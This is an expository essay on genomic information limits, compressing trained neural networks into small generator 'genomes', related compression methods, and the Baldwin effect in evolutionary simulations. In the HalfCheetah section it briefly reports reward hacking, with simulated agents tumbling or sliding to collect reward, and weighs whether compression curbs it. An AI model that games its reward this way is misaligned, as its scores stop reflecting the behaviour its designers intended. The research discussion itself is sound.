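At two bits per base, 8.2% of the genome comes to about 4.9 × 10⁸ bits, or 61 MB. Converting bases to bits this way can overstate or understate the information they carry, so 61 MB is not necessarily a new upper bound.

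Peck and Waxman show how the usual count can be too high. They use a standard model of evolution in which a population climbs to a local peak, a genome that any single change would make worse. If the effect of every base depends on every other base, a random genome of five million bases reaches a peak after only about 17 helpful mutations. Every base is then under purifying selection, so the usual count gives ten million bits, although selection has changed only about 17 bases and the rest are random. Real genomes are far less extreme, but interactions between genes are common.

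The count can also be too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022, *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*) agree that strongly selected DNA probably holds less than two bits per base, because several sequences often do the same job. But they point out that very weak selection across a huge number of sites could store considerable information in DNA that looks unselected. In one of their simulations, weak selection on 1,000 sites stored only 0.088 bits per site, but 88 bits in total. So the only strict upper limit is still the full 6 × 10⁹ bits, and 61 MB is a reasonable working figure.

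None of these percentages covers only the DNA that matters for the brain. A gene that helps build neurons may also help build a kidney, so the bits can't be divided cleanly between organs. If half of the 4.9 × 10⁸ bits mattered for the brain, that would be about 30 MB, but the half is only a guess.

### How fast selection can add information

The amount of useful information in a genome also depends on how much natural selection has had time to add. If selection is slow enough, the genome may contain far less than it has room for.

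The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate. He defined the information in an adaptation as −log₂ of the probability of its arising by chance. Selection adds information by making favoured variants more common, and it does so at the expense of individuals that lack them. If half of each generation fails to reproduce for want of a better gene, the share of individuals with that gene can at most double, which is a gain of one bit. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, gives the general rule as

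H = Lₑ / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 Lₑ bits per generation

where Lₑ is the fitness a population loses while it replaces old gene variants with better ones. He put Lₑ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. This number rests on a hypothesis of his own, that mutation rates and other genetic parameters evolve so as to keep the total loss of fitness as small as possible. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, concludes that the ancestors of today's higher animals have gained around 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began, about 500 million years ago.

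Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995, using a measure based on visible traits. By this measure, a population that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue gains one bit. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the limit as about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per pair. With four offspring, the limit is one bit per generation, shared among all the animal's traits. Worden then supposes, "for illustration", that brains received a tenth of a bit per generation. Over some 100 million generations, this adds up to ten million bits, or 1.25 MB, for the design of any animal brain. He also infers that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates.

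The physicist David MacKay came to a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The fitness of random genomes has a spread on the order of √G. If only the fitter half of each generation breeds, average fitness rises by about that much, and sexual recombination restores the spread by shuffling the parents' genes. The population gains on the order of √G bits per generation, or 10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits, compared with about one bit with mutation alone.

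Worden calls this model absurd. He argues that proteins and organs need many parts to work together, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, and a single failed part can bring it to zero. His point about failed parts is good, but multiplying effects doesn't by itself invalidate MacKay's result. When only the fitter half breeds, only the ranking of individuals matters, and a product of positive numbers ranks them exactly as the sum of their logarithms does. The result could fail if genes depended on each other so strongly that a variant helped in one body and harmed in another.

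Worden also objects that MacKay counts good positions without properly defining information. The definition matters at the start. Under the one Hledík and colleagues use, which measures how far selection shifts the odds of each possible outcome, the first generation in MacKay's model gains only about half a bit. But the gains grow as the population improves. After about √G generations, nearly every position is good and the genome holds close to G bits under either definition, so the average gain is still of order √G bits per generation.

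Hledík and colleagues prove the most general limit so far, which is higher than Kimura's and Worden's by a factor of the population size. The older limits assume that selection makes a favoured variant certain to take over the population. This requires a lot of selection per bit of information, because much of that selection goes into making the variant spread quickly rather than determining whether it takes over. Slightly improving the odds of very many variants requires far less selection per bit.

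For an effective population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, the new limit is about 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could add 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in a million generations. At Kimura's rate, this would take two billion generations. Hledík and colleagues think the faster rate is unlikely to have occurred, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

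Mutation also destroys information, and early work suggested that selection could maintain only about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. At one mutation per 100 million bases, that limit is 100 million bases, or 25 MB. A forum post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, argues for the same limit on meaningful human DNA, but its addendum reports that simulations of a sexually reproducing population did not match it. Hledík and colleagues find that weak selection with recombination can maintain much more.

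| Basis for the estimate | Bits | Gap to a full list of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every base in the genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁵ |
| 13% of bases | 8 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁶ |
| 8.2% of bases | 5 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10⁶ |
| 3.5% of bases, strict threshold | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Kimura's rate since the Cambrian | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Worden's illustration, brain only | 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁸ |

The last two rows depend on limits that Hledík and colleagues have shown to be too strict in general. Those rows could still roughly describe what happened, but they are not reliable upper bounds.

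### What the count rules out

The genome is too small to contain a list of arbitrary connections. There are at most 2^(6 × 10⁹) different genomes of human length, so if the surrounding conditions and the cell that reads the genome are held fixed, these genomes can specify at most that many wiring patterns. A list of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits could distinguish 2^(3.7 × 10¹⁵) patterns. Almost all of them could therefore arise only if chance or experience supplied the information the genome lacks.

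But a working brain may not need arbitrary wiring. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues list more realistic rules, in which growing nerve fibres find their targets by chemical markers on cell surfaces, or the same small circuit repeats across the cortex. Suppose a brain had 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome gave a ten-bit connection probability for each ordered pair of types. The table would take 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 MB, whether the brain had a million neurons or a hundred billion. Individual connections would form at random according to these probabilities, so the genome would not have to list them.

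It is harder to see how such rules could produce specific skills. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules can't directly encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's innate fear of fox odour. They compressed trained artificial networks to test whether a compact code can capture a skill. Zador mentions a very different kind of short rule, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule takes few bits to write down, but following it requires an enormous search.

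The size of the gap therefore can't settle how much of behaviour is innate. Compact wiring rules could make most of it innate, or most of it could be learned, with experience supplying the missing information. The gap also doesn't show that the built-in part is small in absolute terms. The working figure for the selected part of the human genome, 4.9 × 10⁸ bits, is about 200,000 times the length of the image-recognition network's 280-character definition (without its software library). That leaves room for many specific biases about what to notice, fear and learn.

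## Compressing a trained network into a small artificial genome

A short code can hold a specific skill, at least for artificial networks. Shuvaev and colleagues showed this by training small neural networks to generate the weights of much larger ones. In one experiment, fewer than 2,000 numbers generated a network with 636,010 parameters that recognized 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own. The experiments provide weaker evidence that compressing a network into a small genome also helps it learn new tasks.

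### How the algorithm works

The p-network (short for phenotype network) performs the task, and the much smaller g-network (genomic network) generates its starting weights. The g-network takes the labels of two units in the p-network as input, rather than an image, and returns the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every connection produces all the weights.

In the digit experiment, each label is a string of ten binary digits, so the g-network has 20 inputs. Shuvaev and colleagues liken each digit to the presence or absence of one kind of molecule on a neuron's surface. A pixel's label gives its row and column in Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which consecutive numbers differ by a single digit. With two digits, the numbers 0 to 3 become 00, 01, 11 and 10. Nearby pixels therefore have similar labels, so the g-network can easily give them similar weights. The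 hidden units between the input and the output have no natural order, so the researchers simply numbered them.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Start the p-network with random weights and train it briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. Each training example consists of two labels and the weight that connects those two units.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximations.
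4. Train the p-network briefly from there, then return to step 2.

The g-network is too small to copy the weights exactly, so each replacement loses some of what the p-network has learned. The p-network then resumes training from the weights the g-network produced. After 500 rounds, the pair usually settles on weights that do the task and follow a pattern simple enough for the g-network to reproduce. The researchers then generate the weights one last time and measure the p-network's initial performance, which is how well it does the task before any training of its own.

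A more direct design would send the p-network's errors on the task straight back to the g-network. Shuvaev and colleagues found this inefficient, as they explain in their 2021 preprint, because the program must generate every weight again for each small batch of images. Alternating has its own difficulty in deep networks. An untrained g-network produces such poor weights that the p-network's units all output zero, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to improve. For photographs, the researchers therefore blended the generated weights with those from the previous round of training:

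W = β × (trained weights) + (1 − β) × (generated weights), where β = e^(−n/20) in round n

By round 100 the trained weights make up less than 1% of the blend.

The researchers describe their goal as minimizing

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

Here E₀(G) is the error, before any training, of the p-network that genome G generates. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for a smaller genome. This is close to the minimum description length principle, except that it uses the error instead of the number of bits needed to encode exceptions.

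In practice, the researchers choose the number of g-network parameters in advance, as a stand-in for H(G), and look for the lowest error at that size. Training the g-network reduces E₀ only indirectly, because it minimizes the difference between two sets of weights, and an error in a crucial weight counts no more than an equal error in a useless one. A g-network of the same size might therefore do better than the published ones.

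### Handwritten digits from 1,973 parameters

MNIST is a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The p-network that classifies them has 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit. It has 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 weights and 810 biases, which act as the units' thresholds, for a total of 636,010 parameters. Ordinary training raises its accuracy from 10%, which is chance, to about 98% in about 20 passes through the training images (epochs).

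The genome consists of one g-network for each of the two layers of weights and a third for the hidden units' biases. In the largest version, each weight-generating network has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and one output, or 951 parameters in total. The two weight-generating networks have 1,902 parameters together, and the bias-generating network has 61. Adding the ten output biases, which the researchers left uncompressed, brings the total to 1,973. The full network has 636,010 parameters, so the compression is 322-fold.

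The p-network that this genome generates gets 94% of new digits right before training. Shuvaev and colleagues call this almost equal to the fully trained network's accuracy, although the p-network makes three times as many errors (6% against 2%). Accuracy falls less than one might expect with smaller genomes, to 91% with 1,353 parameters and 79% with 613, which is fewer than one per pixel.

Trained weights differ from standard random weights in their overall spread, and this difference alone may have helped. To test this, the researchers shuffled the generated weights. Initial performance fell to chance, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. But the shuffled network still learned markedly faster than usual. Some of the benefit of a generated starting point can therefore come from well-scaled weights that contain no knowledge of digits. Any experiment that measures learning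 speed needs the same control.

The compressed skill also took more training than usual. Its 500 rounds used 10,000 images each, or about 83 epochs in total, compared with about 20 for ordinary training. The photograph experiment described below used 500 rounds of ten epochs each. The skill is innate for the p-network, since it is present before the inner loop begins, but the outer loop had to learn it from a great deal of data.

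### What the ratio means in bits

The 322-fold figure compares numbers of parameters, and converting it to bits depends on the precision of each network. At 32 bits per parameter, the genome takes 63,136 bits, or about 8 kB, and the p-network takes about 20.4 million bits, or 2.5 MB. The ratio stays at 322 if both networks use the same precision, but they don't have to. The following combinations assume that each network would still work at the precision shown, which the experiment did not test.

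| Bits per p-network parameter | Bits per g-network parameter | Compression in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 322-fold |
| 8 | 32 | 81-fold |
| 4 | 32 | 40-fold |
| 32 | 8 | 1,289-fold |

The g-network probably needs higher precision than the p-network, because rounding one g-network parameter changes many p-network weights at once. If so, the fair compression ratio is below 322, possibly far below.

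The size of the genome is a more useful estimate of built-in knowledge than the ratio, because starting with a needlessly large p-network raises the ratio. The genome's 63,136 bits, plus a short program for the layout and labels, are an upper limit on the description length of a network that classifies digits with 94% accuracy. Listing the correct answers for the 60,000 training images would take about 199,000 bits, at log₂ 10 bits each. The genome is about a third of that size, so it is too small to contain the list.

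### Photographs, and learning something new

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. To classify them, Shuvaev and colleagues used a nine-layer convolutional p-network with about 1.4 million parameters, and gave each layer one g-network for its weights and another for its biases. Initial performance was 76% at 92-fold compression, 72% at 146-fold and 56% at 361-fold, compared with 89% for the fully trained network. These ratios don't count the inductive bias supplied by the convolutional layout, which stayed fixed throughout. The researchers report that the method also worked on the ImageNet and Caltech-256 image collections.

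The genome gave the p-network knowledge of the task but did not make it learn that same task any faster. A p-network that began at 76% improved from there just as a randomly started network does once it reaches 76%, and their learning curves overlapped when shifted along the time axis.

A head start could still matter a great deal to an animal. The researchers illustrate this with a model in which the probability of being alive changes at each step according to

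p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

where c(t) is the share of correct responses and α is the cost of errors. If α is 0.1, an animal that begins at 94% correct has a 0.6% chance of dying in the first step, and one that begins at 10% has a 9% chance. Animals with the innate skill take over the simulated population within several dozen generations. The model charges nothing for innate skill, however, so this outcome is close to inevitable. The researchers themselves point out that it doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

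They also hoped that a genome made for one task would help with a related one. They first tested this on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows ten kinds of clothing. A p-network generated by the digit genome learned it somewhat more slowly than one with random weights. They suggested that both datasets are too simple to require general knowledge of images, and then tested a harder pair.

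This time they started with weights from the CIFAR-10 network and trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. When they carried over all nine layers, training took about one epoch instead of about 20. The compressed and uncompressed weights worked equally well, so the genome kept what was useful for the new task in 92 times fewer numbers.

The results depended on which layers were carried over. With only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in about 3.2 epochs and the uncompressed version in about 4.8. Compression also helped when the first two layers were carried over, but generated weights in the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. This makes sense if early layers respond to features that most photographs share, while late layers are specific to the ten original categories. However, the plotted comparison doesn't include shuffled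 early layers, so better-scaled weights could explain part of the early layers' advantage.

### Video games and a simulated cheetah

Animals rarely learn from labelled examples, so Shuvaev and colleagues also tried tasks in which a program learns from rewards. One was BeamRider, a video game about shooting enemy ships, with a p-network of 3.3 million parameters. The generated networks started close to the trained score, even at about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves about 900 parameters. Results for Space Invaders were similar. In BeamRider, a network with random weights already earns about half the trained score, so the genome has much less to supply than it did for digits, and the higher compression ratios are less impressive than they sound.

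HalfCheetah is a simulated running animal. Its network receives 17 numbers that describe the body's position and movement, and sets the forces at six joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with the force used. The main result uses only 4.9-fold compression, though initial performance declined modestly at higher compression.

| Task | p-network parameters | Genome parameters | Compression | Before training | After ordinary training |
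|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 900 | about 3,500-fold | near the trained score | about twice the random score |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | about 1,240 | 4.9-fold | near the trained score | often by tumbling or sliding |

The low ratio for HalfCheetah mostly reflects its small p-network. In absolute terms its genome is smaller than the one for digits.

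In HalfCheetah, ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, and these earned about as much reward as normal runners. This is reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designer did not intend. The p-networks that began with generated weights always ran normally. Shuvaev and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that compression discouraged reward hacking, which they regard as a form of overfitting, or fitting accidental details of the training conditions.

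The evidence for this is thin. The learning curves come from four independent runs. If ordinary training produced a normal gait half the time, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of getting four normal gaits by luck. Shuvaev and colleagues say that odd gaits are typical of ordinary training but don't give a rate. It is also debatable whether sliding counts as overfitting, since it does exactly what the reward function rewards.

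In a second, more informative test, the researchers raised gravity by 50% and let both kinds of network continue learning. The compressed networks did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed ones learned much more slowly. The researchers say this is because the uncompressed cheetahs first had to unlearn their odd gaits. If so, an uncompressed cheetah that happened to run normally should adapt just as quickly, and compression would help only indirectly, through its effect on gait. Comparing compressed and uncompressed networks with the same gait would test this explanation.

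### Does compression act as a regularizer?

A regularizer discourages a learner from fitting accidents in its training data, with the aim of improving its performance on new cases. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the genomic bottleneck acts as a regularizer, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats the claim. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Zador wonders whether the genome's limited capacity is "a feature, not a bug".

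The bound from description length gives the idea some theoretical support. With 60,000 training images and 99% confidence, the error on new images can exceed the training error by at most 60 percentage points for a genome of 63,136 bits, or 30 points if eight bits per parameter are enough. For the full list of 32-bit weights, the bound is far above 100 points and therefore uninformative. These are worst-case limits, however, and ordinary training already gives an error of just 2% on new digits.

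Compression lowered accuracy on the original tasks. The generated networks scored 94% on digits and 76% on photographs, compared with 98% and 89% for the original networks. These accuracies, like all those above, are for images that the networks had not seen in training. An effective regularizer would normally raise accuracy on such images, or at least not lower it by this much.

The case therefore depends on transfer to new tasks, where the results are mixed. Compression helped in the early layers of the photograph network and probably helped the cheetah. It didn't help with clothing, and the late layers of the photograph network hurt performance. The researchers' explanation, that MNIST is too simple, is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the failure, and the late layers failed on the harder task too. A simpler explanation is that a compressed network transfers well when the old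 and new tasks have a lot in common. Compression may then remove some unhelpful detail, but it can't make the tasks more alike.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) have since reported signs of regularization in a different kind of network, in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They used two memory tasks, in one of which the network receives a stream of bits and must determine whether the last n bits contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to a limit N. They built the network from copies of a single module and added a copy each time N rose by one. A g-network generated the connections between successive copies, and for comparison they also trained those connections directly.

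The generated connections were far more regular than directly trained ones. Weights between the same pair of units had correlations of 0.67 to 0.90 across copies, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. The generated connections also withstood random noise better, especially in small modules. However, some g-networks took much longer than others to begin learning, depending on their random starting weights.

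Hamidi and colleagues interpret the regularity of the generated weights as regularization, but a small network that computes every weight from a few inputs is bound to produce fairly regular weights. Regular weights don't by themselves mean better predictions on new cases. The noise test also has a problem, because both kinds of network received the same absolute amount of noise although their weights differed in scale. If the generated weights are larger, the same noise disturbs them proportionally less.

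### Other ways to shrink a network

Pruning, the most familiar alternative to the g-network for producing a small genome, removes the weights that matter least. Shuvaev and colleagues cite work in which it eliminates 90% of parameters with little loss of accuracy. Removing 90% of the digit network's weights would leave 63,520, or about 2.0 million bits at 32 bits each. Recording which weights remain would add about 300,000 bits, so the network's description would shrink about 8.7-fold overall.

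Pruning is therefore the better choice when accuracy matters more than size. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that it doesn't solve the problem of fitting the brain's wiring into the genome, because the cortex is already very sparse and a list of its connections is still far too long. In their 2021 preprint, they also say that pruned networks are typically hard to train and that "winning tickets", small subnetworks that learn well from their original random weights, perform poorly at first. The journal version omits both remarks.

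Hypernetworks are more closely related. In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) trained one network to generate another's weights from an embedding, a short list of learned numbers that describes a layer. For one layer of a digit-reading network, an embedding of four numbers and a hypernetwork of 4,240 parameters generated 12,544 weights, a compression of only about threefold. Accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training.

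*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) defines a hypernetwork as any auxiliary network that generates another network's parameters, so the g-network is a hypernetwork too. The important difference is that, as the generated network gets larger, a g-network's labels grow much more slowly than the parameters of Ha and colleagues' hypernetwork. In their example, increasing the layer's input and output channels from 16 to 32 would quadruple its weights and double the hypernetwork's parameters. Barabási and Beynon (2021) describe a related method in which rules about which neurons are compatible produce the weights, and training never updates the weights directly.

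A third option is to leave part of the wiring to chance. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the p-network's units into cell types. The genome stores the average and spread of the connection weights for each pair of types. A program then draws each weight at random, so the same genome produces a different network every time.

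On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original g-network performed better initially at low compression, and the random version did better at high compression. The random version did less well on movement tasks. Even without compression, with a separate type for every hidden unit, it earned only about 75% of an ordinary network's reward with a simulated four-legged ant and about 45% with HalfCheetah. That loss must come from the randomness or its training method. Performance dropped quickly at around 16 cell types.

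The random version also produced a surprising result. With 64 cell types, the ant networks drawn at random did better on average than a single network with every weight set to its mean. Lachi and colleagues explain this with an approximation that holds when the spread is small:

average loss of random networks − loss of the mean network ≈ ½ Σ λᵢ E[ρᵢ²]

Loss is the error that training tries to reduce, λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, and E[ρᵢ²] is the average squared distance that a random draw moves in that direction. If the mean network were at a minimum of the loss, every λᵢ would be positive and the random networks would do worse than the mean network. They do better, which requires directions in which the loss curves downward, and Lachi and colleagues argue that gradient descent increases the spread in exactly those directions. Training also scored only random draws, so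 it did not directly optimize the mean network's performance.

Lachi and colleagues suggest that this kind of variety could help a population survive when conditions change. Among 100 networks for a four-legged robot, skill on rough ground had no significant correlation with skill on stairs (r = 0.065), but in the ant, networks that did well with normal legs also tended to do well with longer ones (r = 0.64). Variety like that among the four-legged robot's networks would be useful to a species that lives in several habitats, although the experiment did not simulate competition or survival.

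| Method | What the genome has to store | Minimum growth as the network gains units |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | every surviving connection and its weight | with the number of connections |
| Hypernetwork | the generator and the learned embeddings | with the number of units |
| g-network | the generator only | with the logarithm of the number of units |
| Random wiring by cell type | a mean and a spread for each pair of types | none, if the number of types stays the same |

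### Why the genome might grow only with log N

Shuvaev and colleagues argue that a g-network can work for even a very large brain because the labels lengthen slowly as the number of units grows. Giving each of N units a different label takes log₂ N binary digits. Doubling the size of the p-network therefore adds one digit to each label and two inputs to the g-network. If the g-network's first hidden layer has 30 units, those two inputs add only 60 parameters.

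For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, each label would need 37 bits, so the g-network, which takes two labels, would have 74 inputs. With the same hidden layers as in the digit experiment, it would have 2,571 parameters, compared with 951 for a layer of the digit network. At 32 bits each, the parameters would take up about 10 kB.

Ten kilobytes is too little to describe everything innate in a human brain. The calculation gives the size of the smallest g-network that can tell 10¹¹ neurons apart, but does not show whether such a network could generate useful connections between them. The whole genome grows logarithmically with the number of neurons only if the wiring rule stays equally complicated as the brain grows. That is reasonable for a brain that grows by repeating the same circuits, but much less so for one that also gains more kinds of innate skill, which would require wider or deeper g-networks.

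The argument also leaves out the information needed to assign the labels. In the experiments, a few lines of code assign them, but an embryo has to get the right combination of molecules onto each neuron, and the instructions for doing so take up part of the genome. The labels can also contain useful knowledge, since Gray code in effect gives the g-network information about which pixels are neighbours. Numbering the hidden units adds no such knowledge, but because their order doesn't affect what the p-network computes, training can find an order that suits the labels.

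The published experiments don't test the scaling directly. The CIFAR-10 network has about twice as many parameters as the digit network, but its genome is more than seven times larger and its initial performance is lower, partly because each of its nine layers has its own g-networks and partly because photographs are harder than digits. Hamidi and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They added dozens of modules while their generator stayed nearly the same size, but the modules were copies of one another with similar connections between them, which is the easiest case for a compact rule. They also replaced the binary labels with ten learned numbers for each unit, so that part of the genome grows in proportion to module size. A proper test would keep the task and target accuracy fixed, enlarge the p-network, and find the smallest g-network that still works at each size.

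## Dividing the work between evolution and learning

The g-network supplies a weight for every connection, but a genome can leave some weights for the individual to learn. Anyone designing a learner therefore has to decide which ones to leave. The usual advice is to build in what stays the same from one generation to the next and let the individual learn what varies. A deer mouse, for example, can inherit the design of its burrow but has to learn the layout of the field where it is born.

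This advice is incomplete because learning can also help evolution discover things that never change. The classic demonstration is a simulation small enough to check with a calculator.

### Twenty connections and 1,000 guesses

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, imagined an organism whose network has 20 possible connections and gives no benefit unless all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection, and it can make the connection right, make it wrong or leave it open. An organism with open connections guesses settings for all of them at random, up to 1,000 times in its life, and stops if it finds the right combination. Organisms with higher fitness have more offspring on average. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness formula as

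F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

where i is the number of guesses the organism used. An organism with every connection right at birth scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1.

If k connections are open and the rest are right, a single guess succeeds with probability 2^(−k). At least one of 1,000 guesses succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 2^(−k))^1,000. With ten open connections, this is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. The fitness values below are Harvey's, and the last column follows from them.

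| Open connections | Average guesses needed | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Expected fitness | Gain in fitness from one more connection right at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 | 22% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.14 | 58% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 | 48% |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.23 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | almost 100% | 19.96 | 0.2% |

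Each connection holds one bit, so every bit missing from the genome doubles the average number of guesses. Levin's measure of complexity likewise treats one bit of program length as equivalent to a doubling of running time. A learner that could tell when it was getting closer would need far fewer guesses.

An organism that cannot learn has one chance to get all 20 connections right, with odds of about one in a million. In a population of 1,000, a perfect organism would appear about once in a thousand generations. It would probably leave no perfect descendants, because sexual reproduction would mix its genes with those of a partner that had many of the connections wrong. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated population never solved the problem without learning.

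With learning, they started from 1,000 organisms whose genes were, on average, a quarter right, a quarter wrong and half open. In *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, Belew (1990) estimated that about two of these first organisms would succeed, and reported that his simulations agreed. The estimate looks too high. About three in 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and Belew's formula assumes that each of these has ten open genes. But on average two thirds of their genes are open, or about 13 of the 20, which lowers the expected number of successes to about 0.6.

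A few early successes are enough to spread their genes through the population, because their fitness is much higher than everyone else's. In Harvey's runs, organisms with a fitness near 20 typically appeared between generations 5 and 15. Within about ten generations of the first success, half or more of the population's genes usually came from that organism.

### The Baldwin effect and its cost

The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning on evolution when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896. Under Lamarckian inheritance, by contrast, a parent's discoveries would go directly into its offspring's genes. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms pass on the genes they were born with, including the open ones. Organisms with more of the right genes learn sooner and have more offspring, so those genes become more common. Houghton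 (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

The effect has two stages. First, selection favours organisms that can learn the useful behaviour. Then it favours those that have less to learn, so a skill that every generation once had to learn can become innate. Biologists call the second stage genetic assimilation.

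Learning reduces the number of organisms the search needs, though it may take more guesses. One generation of 1,000 organisms can make a million guesses, almost as many as there are possible settings. If the population needs 20 generations, it uses 20,000 organisms and up to 20 million guesses, while blind search needs about a million organisms with one guess each. Learning therefore uses fewer resources overall if producing an organism takes more than about 20 guesses do. This is plausible for animals, but in a computer program, producing an organism and making a guess may take about the same amount of computation.

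Learning might also be much less useful if partial solutions had some value. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would have difficulty searching without it. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) criticizes the broader claim that learning speeds up evolution, calling the speed-up an illusion with computational roots. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, no algorithm can find the isolated peak efficiently unless something smooths the landscape around it, as learning does.

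More recent work does find an advantage outside this one model. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) report that Baldwinian and Lamarckian algorithms both consistently outperformed purely Darwinian ones, which don't improve individuals during their lifetimes. They also analysed a simple algorithm, which keeps one candidate solution and tries one mutated copy at a time, on a benchmark with a parameter k. The running time did not depend on k with Baldwinian evolution, but it rose steeply with k for the other two kinds. So on some problems it is better not to pass on what the parent learned.

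Hinton and Nowlan's organisms must also be able to recognize when they have found the right combination, or at least when they have improved. The count of 20 bits doesn't include this ability, which Hinton and Nowlan note must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin.

### Why some connections stay open

Hinton and Nowlan noticed that evolution did not make all 20 connections innate. They explained that an organism with only a few open connections learns them almost immediately. Getting the last connection right at birth saves two guesses on average and raises fitness by only 0.2%.

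This explains why selection weakens towards the end, but not why Hinton and Nowlan's published graph appears to level off with about 45% of genes still open. At that point, with nine connections open, having one more right at birth would raise expected fitness by 31%, so selection is still strong. Belew's version levelled off with about 30% of genes open. Harvey repeated the simulation 20 times for 500 generations each and ended with between 6% and 20% open. He couldn't account for the original 45%, and suggested that it might come from a quirk in the program or a loosely drawn graph.

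Harvey attributes the remaining open connections to luck. The first successful organism has some open genes, which spread through the population along with its correct ones, a process called hitch-hiking. Once nearly all the organisms learn quickly, random differences in which ones reproduce matter more than selection. This effect, called genetic drift, can eliminate the correct version of a gene entirely, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulation had no mutation to bring it back. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one connection ended up open in every member of the population.

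A population may still have to learn some things only because the ancestor that happened to succeed first had to learn them. What a population has to learn is therefore not a reliable guide to what is best left to learning.

Assimilation also seems to be uncommon in more complicated systems. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) describes experiments in which computer programs evolve while a standard learning method, such as ridge regression or a random forest, is trained afresh in each generation and never inherited. It tracks how well the best evolved program did alone and with the learner's help. The gap between the two grew in 44 of 63 combinations of problem and learner. It closed in only four, and three of those had no separate learner, so any success was innate by definition. In most cases, evolution produced programs that were more useful to the learner without making the learner unnecessary.

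### What the outer loop can pass on

The genome in Hinton and Nowlan's model has a gene for each connection, which would be impossible in a large brain. A more compact genome could instead encode wiring rules, a layout, learning rules or instructions for growth.

Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, tested wiring rules on handwritten digits. Each unit has activity levels for a number of genes, and a shared table O specifies how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. The weights between two layers are

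W = Xᵢ O Xₒᵀ

where Xᵢ and Xₒ list the gene activity of the input and output units. For a network with 7,840 weights, one gene per unit gave nearly 25% accuracy before any training of the weights themselves, and five genes gave over 80%. Nine genes matched the 93% that ordinary training reaches, but by then the rules needed about 90% as many parameters as the network.

The savings were much larger when a unit's gene activity depended only on its position, as it might with chemical gradients in an embryo. For a network with a hidden layer and about 620,000 weights, rules with roughly 0.025% as many parameters gave over 80% accuracy. However, they did only about as well as a generic compression method that adjusts a few numbers to combine fixed random patterns of weights. The high compression may therefore reflect how easy the digits are more than the merits of biological wiring rules. Barabási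 and Beynon found their rules by gradient descent instead of selection. The published version, *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023), adds that the rules can act as a regularizer on tasks that require adaptation.

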